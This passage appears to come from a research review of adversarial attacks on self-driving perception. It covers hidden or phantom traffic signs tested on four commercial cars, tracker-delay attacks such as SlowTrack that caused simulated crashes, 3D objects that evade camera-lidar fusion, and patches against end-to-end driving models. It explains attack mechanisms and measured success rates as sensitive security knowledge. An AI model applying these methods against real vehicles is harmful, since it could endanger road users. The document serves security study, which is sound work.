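The same group then tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 on sale in the United States (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, NDSS 2025). They used three published hiding attacks, computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to make printed signs, which they placed on a rooftop parking structure. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph and checked whether the car displayed it to the driver.

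This gave 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car. The attack never worked in 28 of them. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid a stop sign all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE failed on every car, despite a reported transfer rate of 89.8%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were keeping detected signs in memory. To check, they showed each car a real sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary track expires after a set time, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its location.

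Such a memory makes hiding harder and fabrication easier. If the car has $m$ separate chances to memorize a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds with probability $x$ each time, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works 3% of the time and fabrication 97%. The full formulas allow the success rate to vary with distance.

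Memory doesn't explain the test results very well, though, because the only car the attacks fooled had it and the one car without it resisted every attack. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly to the cars' detectors.

Wang and colleagues also used their formulas to reassess the hiding and phantom attacks by Zhao and colleagues. On six unseen academic detectors, the hiding attack worked in 38.9% of frames, but accounting for memory reduced its success rate to 12.4%. The phantom poster worked in fewer frames, but its estimated success rate with memory was 64.2%, which makes it look like the stronger attack.

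The phantom figure is encouraging for an attacker, but the researchers calculated it from a formula and didn't test phantom signs on the commercial vehicles. They also averaged over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second, although the shortest display they tested was one second. If a car needs a full second of steady detection, a flickering phantom will do worse than the average suggests and a hiding attack will do better.

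They also didn't test mislabeling. If a car keeps the first label it stores, the attack has to work from far away. If newer labels replace older ones, success at close range matters more for a speed-limit sign. The 2019 study *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car, even though the attackers had no access to its model. A test on one car can't show how widely such attacks would work.

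### Delay as a route to collision

Flooding a detector with boxes can slow NMS, but many trackers limit how many detections they accept. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gets around this limit by building up tracks over successive frames. The attack creates boxes in one region of the image for enough frames to start tracks, then moves to another. It briefly returns to each region before the tracks there expire. Tracks accumulate, and the tracker has to compare every new detection with all of them.

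The table compares SlowTrack with the two earlier flood attacks. The processing times are for YOLOv5 with a simple tracker on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. The crash rates are averages over four perception systems and two traffic scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

| Attack | Processing time | Simulated runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | 199 ms | 20% |
| Overload | 411 ms | 41% |
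| SlowTrack | 1,082 ms | 95% |

Without an attack, processing takes about 21 milliseconds and the car never crashes. A car moving at 15 m/s travels about 16 meters during SlowTrack's delay, so it can easily hit an obstacle even if the detector eventually finds it.

For the simulation, Ma and colleagues measured the delay separately and inserted it into Apollo instead of running the attack on the car's own camera images. The attack also needs the detector's weights. The two earlier flooding attacks failed on unseen detectors, and the researchers left testing theirs on such detectors to future work.

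A later attack, *SlowPerception* (2024), projected the patterns onto real scenes, so it caused delays without digital access to the camera feed. On average, it produced 1,918 tracks and a delay of 2.5 seconds.

### When lidar checks the camera

Many vehicles combine camera images with lidar. A printed pattern can change an object's appearance without changing its shape, so lidar might still detect an object that the camera detector misses.

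Attackers can target an object's shape too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 attack in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera-lidar detector tested. It also describes a 2022 attack that sent false signals to the lidar and compromised all eight perception algorithms in the study, including some that used only lidar.

In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) searched for a single object that both a camera detector and a camera-lidar detector would miss. A language model edits short descriptions of a person's shape, belongings and clothing, and a generator turns them into a 3D figure. The program inserts the figure into recorded driving scenes, simulates its lidar returns and keeps edits that lower the detectors' confidence. The method requires the detectors' boxes and scores, but not their weights.

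The tests used 50 moments from ten nuScenes scenes, with the figure 5 to 15 meters ahead and turned to four angles. Each search queried the detector up to 800 times. The table shows how often the detectors missed the figure. The last three rows use figures from the original search, unchanged.

| Figure and detectors | Camera only | Camera and lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated person | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
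| Optimized, original pair | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| Optimized, new camera detector (DINO) | 57.6% | 96.0% | 53.7% |
| Optimized, new fusion detector (BEVFusion) | 68.0% | 98.7% | 66.2% |
| Optimized, KITTI dataset | 62.6% | 90.8% | 58.9% |

This is strong evidence that adding lidar doesn't guarantee protection, and that the effect can transfer. But a "miss" means only that no box with the target label overlapped the figure enough. The attack would still have counted as successful if the detector had reported an obstacle with another label or a badly placed box, and a planner might avoid the figure in either case. Li and colleagues scored separate frames, so they didn't show whether the figure would remain undetected as a car approached.

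The comparison with older attacks is less reliable. For two of those attacks, the published rate for fooling both detectors is higher than the rate for fooling the camera detector, which is impossible if the rates describe the same trials.

Fabrication has received a more limited test. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes using an infrared laser and electromagnetic interference to create matching false data in the camera and lidar. It inserted the false data directly into KITTI recordings, so it tested how the perception software handles a successful sensor attack, not whether someone could carry one out.

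### Driving models without a list of objects

End-to-end driving models turn sensor data into a planned path or driving command, and may never produce a list of detected objects. An attacker can target the vehicle's behavior directly. The attack may not have to make a tracker start or drop a track, but other parts of the vehicle can still correct the error.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested adversarial patches against three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The patches were meant to make the car either stop or steer out of its lane. The method for stopping the car often worked across systems, while steering attacks needed more tailoring. Two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, steer toward the next GPS point if the model's planned path deviates too far from it, and this rule could override a steering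 attack even when the patch had fooled the model. The attacker had the model's weights in each case, so the result shows that the method generalizes but doesn't show that a single patch transfers between systems.

Some recent planners score thousands of possible paths and choose the best. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose from a fixed set of paths and have no separate safety check on the result. Their attack rewards dangerous behavior, such as driving forward without steering around traffic, leaving the road or braking suddenly. With full access to the model and changes of up to 8 brightness levels in the front camera image, it produced collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7%. It consistently did more damage than an attack that only distorted the image encoder's features, so targeting specific driving behavior can help when the attacker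 has full access to the model.

Transfer has been tested more narrowly. *Beyond Crash* (2026) computed patches on one version of TCP and tried them on two others. Both had different later layers, and one had also been trained further. The patches worked about as well as patches computed using the target's own weights. All three versions used the same type of backbone, so this mainly shows that a software update may not stop an attack.

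Persistence may also matter less for these models. In closed-loop CARLA tests, where each driving decision affects what the camera records next, *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some frames seriously degraded driving.

### Harm, transfer and persistence together

For an attacker without the target's weights, the practical risk of a failure is roughly

$$P(\text{transfers}) \times P(\text{persists} \mid \text{transfers}) \times \text{harm if it persists}.$$

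An attacker without access to the vehicle's detector poses little risk if the attack doesn't transfer to that detector, even if the failure it aims to cause is dangerous. The risk is also small if the attack transfers easily but the error disappears before the vehicle acts. The table shows what researchers have measured for each attack goal.

| Goal | Transfer | Persistence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
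| Vanishing | Measured, with widely varying results | Measured in simulation and on four commercial cars | Measured in simulation |
| Fabrication | Measured for a few posters | Measured for hijacked tracks, otherwise estimated | Measured in simulation |
| Mislabeling | Measured mostly on still images | Not measured separately | Shown by the Tempe crash, but not compared in an experiment |
| Box flood | Measured, with no flood on unseen detectors | Measured on video | Measured by inserting delays into a simulation |

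Researchers have measured all three factors for vanishing attacks and box floods, but the flood results suggest little risk from an attacker without the model's weights. The vanishing measurements come from different attacks and vehicles, so multiplying them wouldn't give a meaningful probability. The commercial-car test comes closest to measuring the combined probability for a single set of attacks. Its 6.67% success rate reflects both transfer and persistence, but the researchers checked only the sign display, not whether a car failed to stop.
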